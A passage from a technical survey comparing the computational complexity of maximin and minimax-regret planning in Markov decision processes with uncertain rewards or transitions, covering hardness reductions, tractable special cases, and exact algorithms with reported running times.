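Every minimax-regret policy must use this probability, p, in state 0. If the formula has a satisfying assignment, p is 2/3. Otherwise p is at most 2/3 − 2/(3n). A planner that could find minimax-regret policies in polynomial time could read p from the policy and decide whether the formula is satisfiable, so finding the policy is NP-hard too.

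A small case shows the effect of a single clause. With three variables there are eight assignments, which form four pairs of opposites, and each clause excludes one pair. The clauses

(x₁, x₂, x₃), (x₁, x₂, not x₃), (x₁, not x₂, x₃), (not x₁, x₂, x₃)

together exclude all eight. Without the last clause, making x₁ false and the other two true satisfies the formula. With all four, the constraints amount to |x₁| + |x₂| + |x₃| ≤ 1, so M is 1/3, as large as the bound 1 − 2/n allows.

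| | First three clauses | All four clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying assignment | x₁ false, x₂ and x₃ true | None |
| M, the minimax regret without state 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Minimax-regret choice of p | 2/3 | 4/9 |
| Maximin choice of p | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The maximin choice of p does not depend on the formula. If the agent tosses a coin in the old states, its value is half of py + 2(1 − p)(1 − y). The worst case is the smaller of p/2, at y = 1, and 1 − p, at y = 0. These are equal at p = 2/3, which guarantees 1/3 whatever the clauses are.

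### Which claims about regret have short certificates

A single reward function r is enough to prove that a policy's max regret is at least δ. A verifier checks that Cr ≤ d, solves an ordinary MDP to get V*(r), and checks that V*(r) − r·f ≥ δ. In the construction, a satisfying assignment gives such an r.

Unless NP = coNP, some true claims that a policy's max regret is at most δ have no short certificate. In the construction, the uniform policy has max regret at most 1 − 2/n exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. If every true claim of this kind had a short certificate, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof of unsatisfiability. Every problem whose yes-answers have short certificates would then also have short certificates for its no-answers. That would mean NP = coNP, which most researchers think is false, though nobody has proved this. A long certificate always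 exists, such as the complete record of a search through all the corners.

In practice, someone who didn't run the planner can easily check a maximin guarantee using the vector y, but may have to repeat most of the search to confirm that a policy's regret never exceeds 3.

The claim that no policy has a max regret below δ does have a short certificate, which is a probability distribution over a few candidate reward functions. Suppose the true reward function r is drawn from this distribution. A rival that sees the draw earns V*(r), and the average of V*(r) over the distribution is easy to compute. An agent that must choose its policy without seeing the draw earns on average at most V* of the mean reward function. The difference between these two values is a lower bound on the agent's average regret, and therefore on its max regret. In the safe/risky problem, let x be 10 with probability 0.1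 and 0 otherwise. The rival earns 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 on average. The mean of x is 1, so the agent earns 1 on average. No policy can therefore have a max regret below 0.9, which taking the risky action with probability 0.9 achieves.

By linear programming duality, some lottery over reward functions gives the exact minimax regret, and it needs at most one more reward function than there are state-action pairs. So deciding whether the minimax regret is at least δ is NP-complete. This result depends on the agent being able to average policies. *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy for many natural Problems* (2023) covers many discrete problems where the agent must pick one whole solution and each cost has its own interval, and it places their minimax-regret versions in a class that most researchers believe is harder than NP.

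Uncertain transitions make checking harder still. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) proves that confirming that a given policy's regret stays below a threshold is coNP-hard, even if the uncertainty at each state-action pair is independent of the rest. A coNP-hard problem is at least as hard as recognising formulas that no assignment satisfies. The worst case can also fall in the interior of the set of candidate transition probabilities. In one of the paper's examples, the gap between the values of two policies is x(1 − x)/(4 − x), where x is an unknown probability, and it is largest at x = 4 − 2√3, about 0.54. This number is irrational, so the witness cannot be written exactly as a fraction. With uncertain rewards and known transitions, some witness always lies at a corner of the reward polytope, and its coordinates are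 fractions of manageable length.

### What the hardness result leaves open

The construction can encode arbitrarily hard formulas, but nothing suggests that the reward polytopes of practical problems resemble the ones it produces. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* studies a related problem, in which the candidates are a finite list of MDPs and the policy must be deterministic. That problem is also NP-hard, yet the paper's exact search proved its answers optimal substantially more often than earlier methods did on the benchmarks tested. The reward-polytope problem is also easy for some classes of input, such as polytopes with few corners.

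The construction also shows little about how hard it is to find approximate answers. With 100 variables, a planner has to distinguish a minimax regret of 1 from one of at most 0.98. In general the gap is 2/n, so the proof excludes a fast method only if the method's error is below 1/n. A fast method that was always within 5% would be compatible with the proof for all large n. Other constructions might exclude more, but there is a limit, at least when the set of reward functions is symmetric about a centre, as it is in the first construction. An ordinary MDP solver can then find an optimal policy for the central reward function, and that policy's max regret is at most twice the lowest possible.

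## Which assumptions the contrast depends on

The contrast between the two rules assumes that inequalities define the set of candidate rewards, that regret compares the agent with the best possible policy, that the agent may randomise, and that it knows the transition probabilities. If the candidates are given as a short list, or if regret compares the agent with one fixed policy, minimax regret becomes as easy to compute as maximin. If policies must be deterministic, or the transition probabilities are uncertain, maximin can become hard to compute as well.

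### Four cases in which regret is easy

Suppose the candidates are a list of K reward functions r₁, …, r_K. A planner can solve K ordinary MDPs to get the best values V*(r₁), …, V*(r_K). These are then constants, and one LP does the rest:

minimise δ over f in F, subject to V*(rᵢ) − rᵢ·f ≤ δ for i = 1, …, K.

In the safe/risky problem with x equal to 0 or 10, the best values are 1 and 10. The constraints become p ≤ δ and 9(1 − p) ≤ δ, and minimizing δ gives p = 0.9, as before.

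Adding every weighted average of the listed functions would not change the answer, because regret is convex in r and so is largest at one of the listed functions. The same set R can therefore be easy or hard depending on how it is described to the planner. In the 10-state example, 100 inequalities describe R, but a list of its corners would have 2⁵⁰ entries. Mastin, Jaillet and Chin prove a similar result for combinatorial problems in *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty*. They show that with a finite list of scenarios and an agent who may randomise, minimax regret is easy whenever the problem with known costs is. They also report that Averbakh and Lebedev showed the same for linear programs in general.

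A reward polytope with few dimensions has few corners, so the planner can list them itself. Suppose every reward is a weighted sum of three known features, and only the three weights are uncertain. At least three inequalities hold with equality at each corner of the set of weights, so 100 inequalities allow at most 100·99·98/6 = 161,700 corners. In D dimensions, m inequalities allow at most mᴰ corners, which is polynomial in m for fixed D. The number of states does not affect this bound, because only the uncertain weights count as dimensions.

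Regret is also easy if only a few policies are nondominated, meaning optimal for some candidate reward function, however many corners R has. Let g₁, …, g_J be their occupancy measures. The combined LP for regret then stays small, with one list of multipliers per policy:

minimise δ over f, δ and z₁, …, z_J, subject to

- the flow equations for f, and f ≥ 0
- Cᵀzⱼ = gⱼ − f, zⱼ ≥ 0 and d·zⱼ ≤ δ for j = 1, …, J.

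With 10 states, 5 actions, 100 inequalities and 20 nondominated policies, this LP has 2,051 unknowns and 1,010 equations. If every state has a positive starting probability, the planner can also find the nondominated policies region by region. A policy is optimal for r exactly when changing its action in any single state doesn't improve it, and each of these conditions is a linear inequality in r. Together, the inequalities define the region of R where the policy is optimal. Solving the MDP for a reward function just across each border of that region gives the neighbouring policies. Oh and Kim build their algorithm on the same optimality condition.

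Finally, regret can be measured against one fixed reference policy with occupancy measure h, such as the policy an organisation already uses. The adversary then chooses only r, and the problem has a single list of multipliers:

minimise d·z over f and z, subject to the flow equations, Cᵀz = h − f, f ≥ 0 and z ≥ 0.

The minimum is never above 0, because f = h is available. So the resulting policy does at least as well as the reference policy, whatever the true reward function is. If the minimum is −2, the policy does better by at least 2. Maximin is the special case in which the reference policy earns 0 under every candidate.

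This guarantee does not limit how much better some third policy might be. In the safe/risky problem, if the reference policy always chooses the safe option, the LP returns that policy, whose max regret in the usual sense is 9. If the reference policy always chooses the risky option, the LP returns that policy.

### Independent reward intervals

In many problems, each reward can vary independently between its own lower bound l(s,a) and upper bound u(s,a). Maximin then reduces to an ordinary MDP. For minimax regret, the closest published result is about linear programs. In *On the complexity of minmax regret linear programming* (2005), Averbakh and Lebedev prove that minimax-regret linear programming is strongly NP-hard when each objective coefficient has its own interval. "Strongly" means that the problem stays hard even if all the input numbers are small.

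Their theorem allows any linear constraints, but an MDP's constraints are flow equations, so the theorem does not automatically cover MDPs. Mastin and colleagues prove that, when the intervals are independent, randomised minimax regret remains easy for combinatorial problems whose solutions either include or exclude each item. The same idea works for an MDP with one starting state and deterministic transitions in which each state can occur at only one time step t, because a deterministic rival policy's discounted visit count for a pair (s,a) is then either c = γᵗ or 0.

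The adversary sets the reward to u if the rival visits the pair, and to l if it does not. The pair adds u(c − f) to the regret in one case and −lf in the other. Both cases fit a single linear function of the rival's visits, so the best rival is an optimal policy for an ordinary MDP with rewards

u − (u − l)·f/c.

This makes max regret quick to evaluate and therefore quick to minimise.

With random transitions, a rival may visit a pair more or less often than f without dropping it, and the trick fails. The following construction shows that minimax regret is then NP-hard, though like the earlier one with logical formulas, it is not a published proof. It starts from max-cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Max-cut is NP-hard, even if we exclude networks in which all links can run between the groups at once,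 which are easy to recognise.

Take such a network with n points and m links. In the starting state, "out" ends the process with reward 0, and "in" leads to each point with probability 1/n. At each point the agent chooses group A or group B. Each link between two points i and j has two link states:

- The process enters the first with probability 1/n if the agent chooses A at i, and with probability 1/n if it chooses B at j.
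- It enters the second with probability 1/n if the agent chooses B at i, and with probability 1/n if it chooses A at j.

With the remaining probability, the process ends. A link state has one action, which gives an unknown reward between −1 and 1 and ends the process. These 2m rewards are independent, and all others are 0.

We count visits in units of γ²/n². A deterministic policy that goes in visits both states of a link once if i and j are in the same group, and otherwise visits one state twice and the other never. Swapping A and B everywhere, along with the two rewards of every link, leaves all values unchanged. By the same averaging argument as before, the agent can therefore toss a coin at every point without raising its max regret. If it does this and goes in with probability p, it visits every link state p times on average.

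- Against a rival that stays out, the worst case is a reward of −1 in every link state, and the regret is 2mp.
- Against a rival that goes in, the adversary sets a reward to 1 where the rival makes more than p visits and to −1 where it makes fewer. A link inside a group adds 2(1 − p) to the regret. A link between groups adds (2 − p) + p = 2. If C links cross, the regret is 2m − 2p(m − C), which is largest for the best division.

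The first figure rises with p and the second falls, so the max regret is smallest where they are equal:

p = m/(2m − C), with C the largest possible number of crossing links.

Every minimax-regret policy must go in with this probability p, so finding such a policy determines the value of C. For example, four points all linked to one another have 6 links, of which at most 4 can cross, and p is 3/4. A triangle with one extra point attached to each corner also has 6 links, but 5 of them can cross, and p is 6/7. The maximin policy stays out in both cases.

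### Deterministic policies

An agent may not be allowed to randomise. For instance, Grand-Clément points out that a random choice between medical treatments may be hard to explain to practitioners. Requiring a deterministic policy makes the maximin problem NP-hard, even with only two candidate reward functions.

The proof uses the problem of splitting a list of positive whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ into two groups with equal sums, which is NP-hard. The MDP has n starting states, each with probability 1/n, and two actions per state, after which the process ends. Under the first reward function, the first action in state i gives reward aᵢ and the second gives 0. Under the second reward function, these rewards are swapped. A deterministic policy therefore puts each number into one of two groups, and its values under the two reward functions are the group sums divided by n. Its worst-case value is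 the smaller of these, so a deterministic policy can guarantee half the total, divided by n, only if an equal split exists.

With the numbers 3, 3, 5 and 9, the most even split is 9 against 11, so a deterministic policy guarantees at most 9/4 = 2.25. An agent that tosses a coin in every state guarantees 2.5. If the last number is 11 instead of 9, an equal split exists, and both kinds of policy guarantee 2.75.

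Splitting numbers is hard only when they have many digits, but with a longer list of reward functions, finding a maximin deterministic policy is hard even when the numbers are small. Let each state stand for a logical variable and each reward function for a clause. A reward function gives 1 whenever the chosen action makes one of its clause's literals true. A deterministic policy then guarantees at least 1/n exactly when its assignment satisfies every clause.

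The restriction also removes the cases where minimax regret is easy to compute. In the splitting problem, the best policy has the same value under both reward functions, so the two rules agree and minimax regret is as hard to compute as maximin. For combinatorial problems, Mastin and colleagues prove that the restriction multiplies the minimax regret by at most K for a list of K scenarios, and by at most 2 for independent intervals. No such bound holds for maximin, as in the one-state example with rewards (1, 0) or (0, 1), where the guarantee falls from 5 to 0.

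### Maximin with uncertain transitions

The value of a policy is not linear in the transition probabilities, which rules out the maximin LP. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1, after which the process returns to the same state with probability x and otherwise ends. Its value v satisfies v = 1 + γxv, so v = 1/(1 − γx). With γ = 0.9, v is 1 at x = 0 and 10 at x = 1, but only about 1.8 at x = 0.5.

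If linear inequalities can link the transition probabilities of different states, even evaluating a policy is hard. This follows by a short reduction from the problem Xu started from, which asks whether some vector x with entries 0 or 1 satisfies Hx ≤ t. Start in one of n states, chosen uniformly at random. From state i the process moves to a second state with probability xᵢ, and from there it reaches a reward of 1 with probability 1 − xᵢ. Otherwise it ends with no reward. The value is γ² times the average of xᵢ(1 − xᵢ). If x can be any vector with entries between 0 and 1 that satisfies Hx ≤ t, the worst-case value is 0 exactly when a solution with entries 0 or 1 exists. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that maximin is NP-hard for general sets of transition probabilities.

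Rectangular uncertainty, where the unknown values at one state-action pair do not restrict those at another, removes this difficulty. The adversary can then choose the worst case separately for each pair, and the best guaranteed values v(s) satisfy

v(s) = max over a of [ min over (r, q) of r + γ · Σ q(s′)v(s′) ],

where (r, q) runs over the candidate rewards and next-state probabilities of the pair (s,a). If linear inequalities describe the candidates, each inner minimum is a small LP. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, credit Suilen and Pérez with proving that maximin takes polynomial time in this case if the discount factor is fixed. Their own contribution is a single LP of polynomial size that yields the best guaranteed values and every optimal policy. They build it by writing out, as linear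 constraints, the steps of an algorithm that repeatedly evaluates a policy in its worst case and then improves its actions.

Zhong and Ye also show two limits of this approach. If the discount factor is part of the input, an LP of this kind that could be built in polynomial time would give a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games, two-player games on graphs for which no such algorithm is known. If the uncertainty is independent across states but links the actions within a state, the only optimal policy can involve irrational probabilities, which an LP with rational coefficients cannot produce through a rational linear formula.

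Rewards that depend on the next state cause a different problem. If such rewards are uncertain together with the transitions, evaluating a policy is NP-hard, by Grand-Clément's proof about groups who all know each other. The proof works even when the uncertainty is independent across states. He credits ChatGPT with finding it, and it is short enough to check by hand. The process moves from the starting state to person j with probability xⱼ. The reward on arrival is minus the total probability of the people whom j knows. Both quantities are linear in x, but the expected reward multiplies them together and is quadratic:

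−Σ xᵢxⱼ, summed over all ordered pairs (i, j) who know each other.

The lowest value is −1 + 1/k by a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, where k is the size of the largest group of people who all know each other. For three people who all know each other, the minimum is at x = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which gives −6/9 = −1 + 1/3. The product disappears if the reward does not depend on the next state. Regret is also hard to evaluate for the same network. If we reverse the sign of the rewards and add an action that always pays 0, the max regret of that action is 1 − 1/k.

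### Regret with uncertain transitions

With known transitions, regret is hard to compute only because there are so many possible rival policies. With uncertain transitions, comparing even two fixed policies can be hard, because the adversary has to choose one set of transition probabilities that both hurts the agent and helps the rival. Engelen and colleagues show this hardness under rectangular uncertainty, except when the two policies share no uncertain state-action pair. The adversary's choices for one policy then don't affect the other, and the comparison takes polynomial time.

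Engelen and colleagues' hardness proof for two policies starts from a logical formula with n variables. For each occurrence of a variable, the adversary sets a separate true-or-false copy by fixing two uncertain transitions, one that certifies "true" and one that certifies "false". One policy earns a reward if every clause contains a literal that is true according to its copies. The other picks a variable at random and checks that all of its copies agree. The rewards are chosen so that the difference in value is 1 if the clauses pass, plus the fraction of variables whose copies agree. This difference reaches 2 only if the formula is satisfiable, and is otherwise at most 2 − 1/n. They then modify the MDP so that the first policy is optimal for all candidate transitions, which makes the max regret of the second policy equal to the largest difference plus a known constant.

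Their results also cover sets of policies from which an agent can pick one after learning the true transitions. A set's regret is the regret of its best member.

| Question | Rectangular uncertainty | General polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Is the max regret of a given policy at most t? | coNP-hard; hard for sums of square roots | ∀ℝ-complete |
| Does some policy have max regret at most t? | NP-hard and coNP-hard; hard for sums of square roots | ∀ℝ-hard, in ∃∀ℝ |
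| Is the max regret of a given set of policies at most t? | ∀ℝ-complete | ∀ℝ-complete |
| Does some set of k policies have max regret at most t? | hard already for k = 1 | ∃∀ℝ-complete |

The class ∀ℝ contains questions that amount to asking whether polynomial inequalities hold for all real values of their variables, and it includes all of coNP. Questions in ∃∀ℝ amount to asking whether some variables can be given real values that make such inequalities hold for all real values of the others. A "complete" problem belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. "Hard for sums of square roots" means at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots of whole numbers, a problem that arises because the worst transition probabilities can be irrational. Algorithms can answer every question in the table using polynomial memory, though possibly not in polynomial time.

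In the general case, polynomials arise from chains of uncertain transitions. If a process survives three steps with probabilities x, x and y, it survives all three with probability x²y. Engelen and colleagues mix such chains, with suitable rewards, to build a policy whose value is any given polynomial, up to a known factor. Checking that another policy, which has value 0, has no regret then means checking that the polynomial is never positive.

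The proofs that minimax regret is hard for a single policy under rectangular uncertainty use a fixed discount factor of 361/400 and uncertainty sets that are line segments. Maximin takes polynomial time on these same problems, so under rectangular transitions the two rules differ in difficulty much as they do when only the rewards are uncertain. If policies must also be deterministic, the regret question is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that most researchers believe is larger than NP. For a problem in this class, the answer is yes when there is a choice such that, for every reply, a quick check succeeds. The exact difficulty for a single randomised policy remains open in both columns.

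Minimax regret is no longer easy to compute when the finite list contains transition functions instead of reward functions. An LP over F handles a list of reward functions because a policy has the same occupancy measure under all of them. A policy's occupancy measure changes with the transition function, so no single polytope describes the choice. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* uses the construction mentioned earlier, in which each clause of a formula has its own MDP, to prove that the problem is NP-hard. The agent sets the variables in order, and the process moves to a rewarding end state as soon as a choice makes the clause true, or to one with no reward if no choice does.

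The proof counts the reward as 1 no matter when it arrives, although the model discounts later rewards. Setting the reward for success at variable i to γ^−(i−1) fixes this, because the discounted reward is then always 1. Some policy then has zero regret exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The paper covers only deterministic policies, but randomising would not help, because a policy that always succeeds must make at least one literal of every clause true for certain. Since the best value is 1 in every MDP on the list, regret is 1 minus the policy's value, and maximin is NP-hard here too.

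Measuring regret against a fixed reference policy does not make the problem tractable either. In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016), Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow study how to improve on a current policy when the next-state probabilities of each state-action pair lie within a known distance of an estimate. They state that minimising regret against this baseline is NP-hard. According to Engelen and colleagues, the 2016 proof restricts the policies, and they supply one without the restriction. Petrik and colleagues also give an exception. If the transitions are known exactly wherever the baseline policy goes, the baseline's value is a constant, and subtracting it leaves an ordinary maximin problem with rectangular uncertainty.

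### The cases side by side

| Setting | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| **Known transitions, uncertain rewards** | | |
| Inequalities linking the rewards | Polynomial (LP) | NP-hard |
| Independent reward intervals | Polynomial (ordinary MDP) | NP-hard by the max-cut construction; polynomial if each pair has a fixed number of visits or none |
| Finite list of reward functions | Polynomial (LP) | Polynomial (K ordinary MDPs, then an LP) |
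| Reward polytope of fixed dimension | Polynomial (LP) | Polynomial (list the corners, then an LP) |
| Few nondominated policies, already listed | Polynomial (LP) | Polynomial (LP) |
| Regret against one fixed policy | Does not apply | Polynomial (LP) |
| Deterministic policies, two reward functions | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| **Uncertain transitions** | | |
| Rectangular sets given by inequalities, fixed discount | Polynomial | NP-hard and coNP-hard |
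| General polytope | NP-hard | ∀ℝ-hard |
| Finite list of transition functions | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Rewards that depend on the next state, uncertain together with transitions | NP-hard to evaluate a policy | NP-hard to evaluate a policy |
| Regret against one fixed policy, rectangular sets | Does not apply | NP-hard; polynomial if that policy's transitions are known |

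## Exact algorithms for minimax regret and their running times

Because the problem is NP-hard, every known exact algorithm can take more than polynomial time on some inputs. Regan and Boutilier published two methods, in 2009 and 2010, that can still solve small problems exactly. Constraint generation looks for one reward function at a time under which the current policy has high regret. This requires a mixed-integer program (MIP), which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. The other method lists all the nondominated policies (those that are optimal for some candidate reward function) and then solves only linear programs.

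### Constraint generation

As an LP, the minimax-regret problem is

minimise δ over f in F, subject to r·g − r·f ≤ δ for every r in R and every g in F.

This LP has infinitely many constraints. Constraints for the corners of R would be enough, but R usually has too many corners. Regan and Boutilier therefore keep a short list of witnesses and alternate between two problems. The master problem is the LP above with constraints only for the witnesses on the list, and it returns a policy f and a value δ. The subproblem finds the max regret of f over all of R and a witness (r, g) that attains it. If this max regret equals δ, the loop stops. Otherwise they add the witness to the list and solve the master problem again.

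The value δ is a lower bound on the minimax regret, because the master problem limits the adversary to the listed witnesses. The max regret of f is an upper bound, because f is an actual policy. When the two values are equal, f is a minimax-regret policy. If the subproblem always returns a corner of R, this happens after finitely many rounds. The master's policy already satisfies the constraint of every listed witness, so each round before the values meet must add a new corner, and R has finitely many.

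The safe/risky problem takes three rounds. As before, x is the risky action's reward and p is its probability. The list starts empty, so the master problem can return any policy. Suppose it returns the safe action.

| Round | Policy from the master | δ (lower bound) | New witness | Max regret (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p = 0 | none | x = 10, rival takes the risky action | 9 |
| 2 | p = 1 | 0 | x = 0, rival takes the safe action | 1 |
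| 3 | p = 0.9 | 0.9 | none needed | 0.9 |

The witness from round 1 adds the constraint 9(1 − p) ≤ δ, which the master problem satisfies with δ = 0 by always taking the risky action. The witness from round 2 adds p ≤ δ. The smallest δ that meets both constraints is 0.9, and the subproblem finds no regret above that. Stopping after round 2 would still show that the risky action's max regret is 1 and that the lowest possible max regret is between 0 and 1.

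The method comes from work on one-shot choices. In *Constraint-based optimization and utility elicitation using the minimax decision criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) used it to recommend a configuration, such as a set of product options, to a customer whose preferences they knew only within bounds, and found it practical enough for real-time interaction. Because a configuration is a discrete choice, the master problem there also needs integer variables, whereas in an MDP the agent can randomise and the master problem is an ordinary LP.

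### The subproblem as a mixed-integer program

The subproblem contains the product r·g of two unknowns. Regan and Boutilier remove it by describing the rival through its values instead of its occupancy measure. Let V(s) be the value of acting optimally from state s under r, and let Q(s,a) be the value of taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. The rival's total value is then Σ p₀(s)V(s), which is linear in V. Since f is fixed, r·f is linear too. The MIP is

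maximise Σ p₀(s)V(s) − r·f over r, V, Q and I, subject to

- Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · Σ P(s,a,s′)V(s′) for all s and a
- V(s) ≥ Q(s,a) for all s and a
- V(s) ≤ Q(s,a) + M(s,a) · (1 − I(s,a)) for all s and a
- Σ I(s,a) over all a = 1 for each s, with every I(s,a) equal to 0 or 1
- Cr ≤ d.

The binary variables I describe the rival's policy, with I(s,a) = 1 meaning that the rival takes action a in state s. For that action, the upper limit on V(s) is Q(s,a), and since V(s) is also at least Q(s,a), the two must be equal. Without this upper limit, maximising the objective would increase V without bound. For the other actions, this big-M constraint loosens the limit to Q(s,a) + M(s,a), which has no effect as long as the constant M(s,a) is large enough.

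A safe choice of M(s,a) can be computed from two ordinary MDPs. One sets every reward to its highest possible value, which gives the largest possible V(s). The other sets every reward to its lowest, which gives the smallest possible Q(s,a). M(s,a) is the difference between the two, and it is safe even if neither of these reward functions belongs to R.

In the safe/risky problem, the largest V is 10 and the smallest Q values are 1 for the safe action and 0 for the risky one, so M is 9 for the safe action and 10 for the risky one. When the agent always takes the risky action, the objective is V − x. If the rival also takes the risky action, V = x and the regret is 0. If the rival takes the safe action, V = 1 and the adversary sets x = 0, which gives a regret of 1.

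A MIP solver normally avoids trying all the combinations. It first lets the binary variables take fractional values, which gives an LP whose optimum is an upper bound on the max regret. It then fixes one variable at 0 and at 1, solves both LPs, and keeps splitting in this way, dropping any branch whose bound is no higher than the regret of a witness it has already found. Tighter bounds let it drop more branches, which is why the size of M matters. For the policy that always takes the risky action, the fractional LP gives 100/19, or about 5.3, while the true max regret is 1. If M were 100 for both actions, the LP would give 50.5.

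Even the best values of M grow with the planning horizon. If every reward lies between 0 and 10 and γ = 0.95, the largest V is 200 and the smallest Q is 0, so M is 200 for every state-action pair, 20 times the range of a single reward.

The 10-state, 5-action MDP requires 50 binary variables, one per state-action pair, and nearly 10 million of their combinations describe a policy. The master problem does not grow this way. For each new witness, it uses only the reward function r and the number Σ p₀(s)V(s), so there is no need to recover the rival's policy.

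### How long constraint generation takes

Regan and Boutilier timed the method on 20 random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions. Each state-action pair had a few possible next states, the discount factor was 0.95, and each of the 50 rewards had its own random interval. They used CPLEX 11, a commercial solver, on a server with two four-core processors. The loop needed relatively few witnesses. The gap between the two bounds shrank very quickly at first, and their plot covers about eight seconds of computation.

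They then kept 5 actions, varied the number of states from 2 to 11, and plotted the running times on a logarithmic axis from 1 millisecond to 100 seconds. They describe the growth only as "super-linear" and conclude that exact computation with this MIP is feasible only for small MDPs. They switched to an approximation for a server-allocation problem with 90 states and 10 actions. In slides for a research proposal, Regan calls the MIP effective for fewer than 10 states.

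These times apply before a user has answered any questions about the rewards. Each answer makes R smaller, and Regan and Boutilier note that the computation generally becomes faster as R shrinks.

The steep growth in running time on random MDPs is weak evidence that the problem is hard outside the contrived cases in hardness proofs, because a general-purpose MIP solver can be slow for reasons specific to the formulation, such as loose big-M bounds. Comparing the solver with an algorithm that uses the structure of the problem would be a better test.

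### Replacing the MIP with a list of policies

The rival in a witness is always a nondominated policy, so restricting the adversary to a complete list of these policies, g₁ to g_J, does not change the maximum regret. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) compares three ways to use such a list with the MIP method.

Xu and Mannor proposed a single LP in which the agent mixes the J policies, with one unknown weight for each. Regan and Boutilier's variant replaces the weights with an occupancy measure f and the flow equations, which gives the combined LP described earlier for few nondominated policies. With 5 states, 5 actions, an interval for each reward and 1,000 nondominated policies, both versions have 50,000 multipliers and 25,000 linking equations. The variant removes fewer than 1,000 of about 51,000 unknowns, so it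 is unsurprising that it ran only slightly faster.

The remaining method keeps constraint generation but drops the MIP. To find the worst witness against f, it solves one small LP for each policy on the list:

maximise r·(gⱼ − f) subject to Cr ≤ d,

and takes the largest result. In the safe/risky problem the list contains just the two actions, and the two LPs give the familiar regrets p and 9(1 − p). In the 5-state example, every round would solve 1,000 LPs, but each has only 25 unknowns and 50 inequalities.

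Regan and Boutilier timed all four methods on random MDPs with 5 actions and 3 to 7 states, 20 of each size. Xu and Mannor's LP took more than 100 seconds on problems with over 1,000 nondominated policies. The MIP method became faster than both of the large LPs as the number of states grew. Constraint generation over the list of nondominated policies took roughly a tenth of the MIP method's time. The comparison favours the list-based methods because it leaves out the time needed to generate the list, which the MIP method doesn't use.

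### Finding the nondominated policies

To build the list, Regan and Boutilier adapted an algorithm for partially observable MDPs, in which the agent cannot see the state directly. The optimal value in those problems is a convex, piecewise linear function of the agent's beliefs, just as V*(r) is of the rewards. Their algorithm, πWitness, starts with an optimal policy for an arbitrary r in R. For each policy on the list and each state-action pair (s,a), it considers an adjusted policy that takes action a at the first step if the process starts in s and otherwise follows the original policy. An LP searches R for a reward function under which the adjusted policy beats every policy on the list. If one exists, an ordinary MDP solver finds the optimal policy for it, and πWitness adds that policy to the list.

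The search is complete when no adjustment succeeds, because the list then contains an optimal policy for every r. If it had no optimal policy for some r, changing a single first action would improve the best listed policy under r (a standard fact about MDPs, if every state has a positive starting probability). The adjusted policy would then beat everything on the list under r, so the LP would have found a successful adjustment.

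With J nondominated policies, n states and k actions, πWitness solves on the order of J·n·k LPs, so its running time is polynomial in the size of the input and of the final list of nondominated policies. But J can be as large as the number of deterministic policies, kⁿ.

The LPs also get larger, because each has one constraint for every policy already on the list. Oh and Kim avoid this by searching region by region. Their geometric traversal algorithm takes the linear inequalities, at most n·k, that define the region of R where a policy is optimal. For each inequality, it solves an LP to find a reward function in R that violates this inequality and satisfies the others. If one exists, an MDP solver finds the optimal policy for it, and the algorithm checks whether that policy is new.

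In the safe/risky problem, the region for the safe action is x ≤ 1. Crossing its border leads to the risky action, whose region is x ≥ 1. Crossing back leads to the safe action, which is already on the list, so the search ends.

The LPs in geometric traversal do not depend on how many policies the algorithm has already found, and a hash table checks for duplicates in constant time, so the total running time is linear in J. However, the algorithm may not be exact. The LP requires a minimum step across the border and accepts any point beyond it, so it could jump over a thin region and miss the policy there, unless the search reaches that region from another side.

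Oh and Kim tested the algorithms on 100 random MDPs with 8 states and 5 actions. With either πWitness or geometric traversal, finding the list took much longer than computing the minimax-regret policy from it. Geometric traversal was significantly faster than πWitness, and Oh and Kim report an improvement of several orders of magnitude on larger problems.

In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier give another method, which works from the corners of the regions. On the region where a listed policy is the best on the list, its shortfall from V*(r) is a convex function of r, so it is largest at a corner. The algorithm solves the MDP at every corner, adds the policy for the corner with the largest shortfall, and redraws the regions. When run to completion on 128-state MDPs, it beat πWitness on problems with 6 unknown rewards, and by a smaller margin on those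 with 8. They also concede that the number of nondominated policies is generally large enough to undermine the whole approach.

### How long the lists get

The number of nondominated policies depends much more on how many rewards are unknown than on how many states there are. In one 2010 test, Regan and Boutilier described each state by several yes-or-no attributes and let the reward depend on only two of them. As the number of states grew from 4 to 64, the average number of nondominated policies rose from 3.5 to 11.3, and the average running time of πWitness rose from 0.06 to 4.9 seconds.

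They then fixed the number of states at 64 and let the reward depend on one to four attributes, each of which adds two unknown numbers. The last column below gives the number of corners of the reward polytope, which is 2^n for n unknowns when each has its own interval. This column is not from their experiment.

| Unknown rewards | Nondominated policies (mean of 20) | πWitness time (mean of 20) | Corners of R |
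|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.05 | 1.1 s | 4 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 4.6 s | 16 |
| 6 | 760 | 1,178 s (20 minutes) | 64 |
| 8 | 6,116 | 80,642 s (22 hours) | 256 |

The standard deviations are nearly as large as the means, so single problems can be far easier or harder than these averages.

Oh and Kim report lists of similar length, with an average of 1,252 nondominated policies for reward sets of dimension 3 and 10,697 for dimension 4, both with 64 states. These numbers are closest to Regan and Boutilier's for 6 and 8 unknowns, so Oh and Kim probably use "dimension" to mean the number of attributes.

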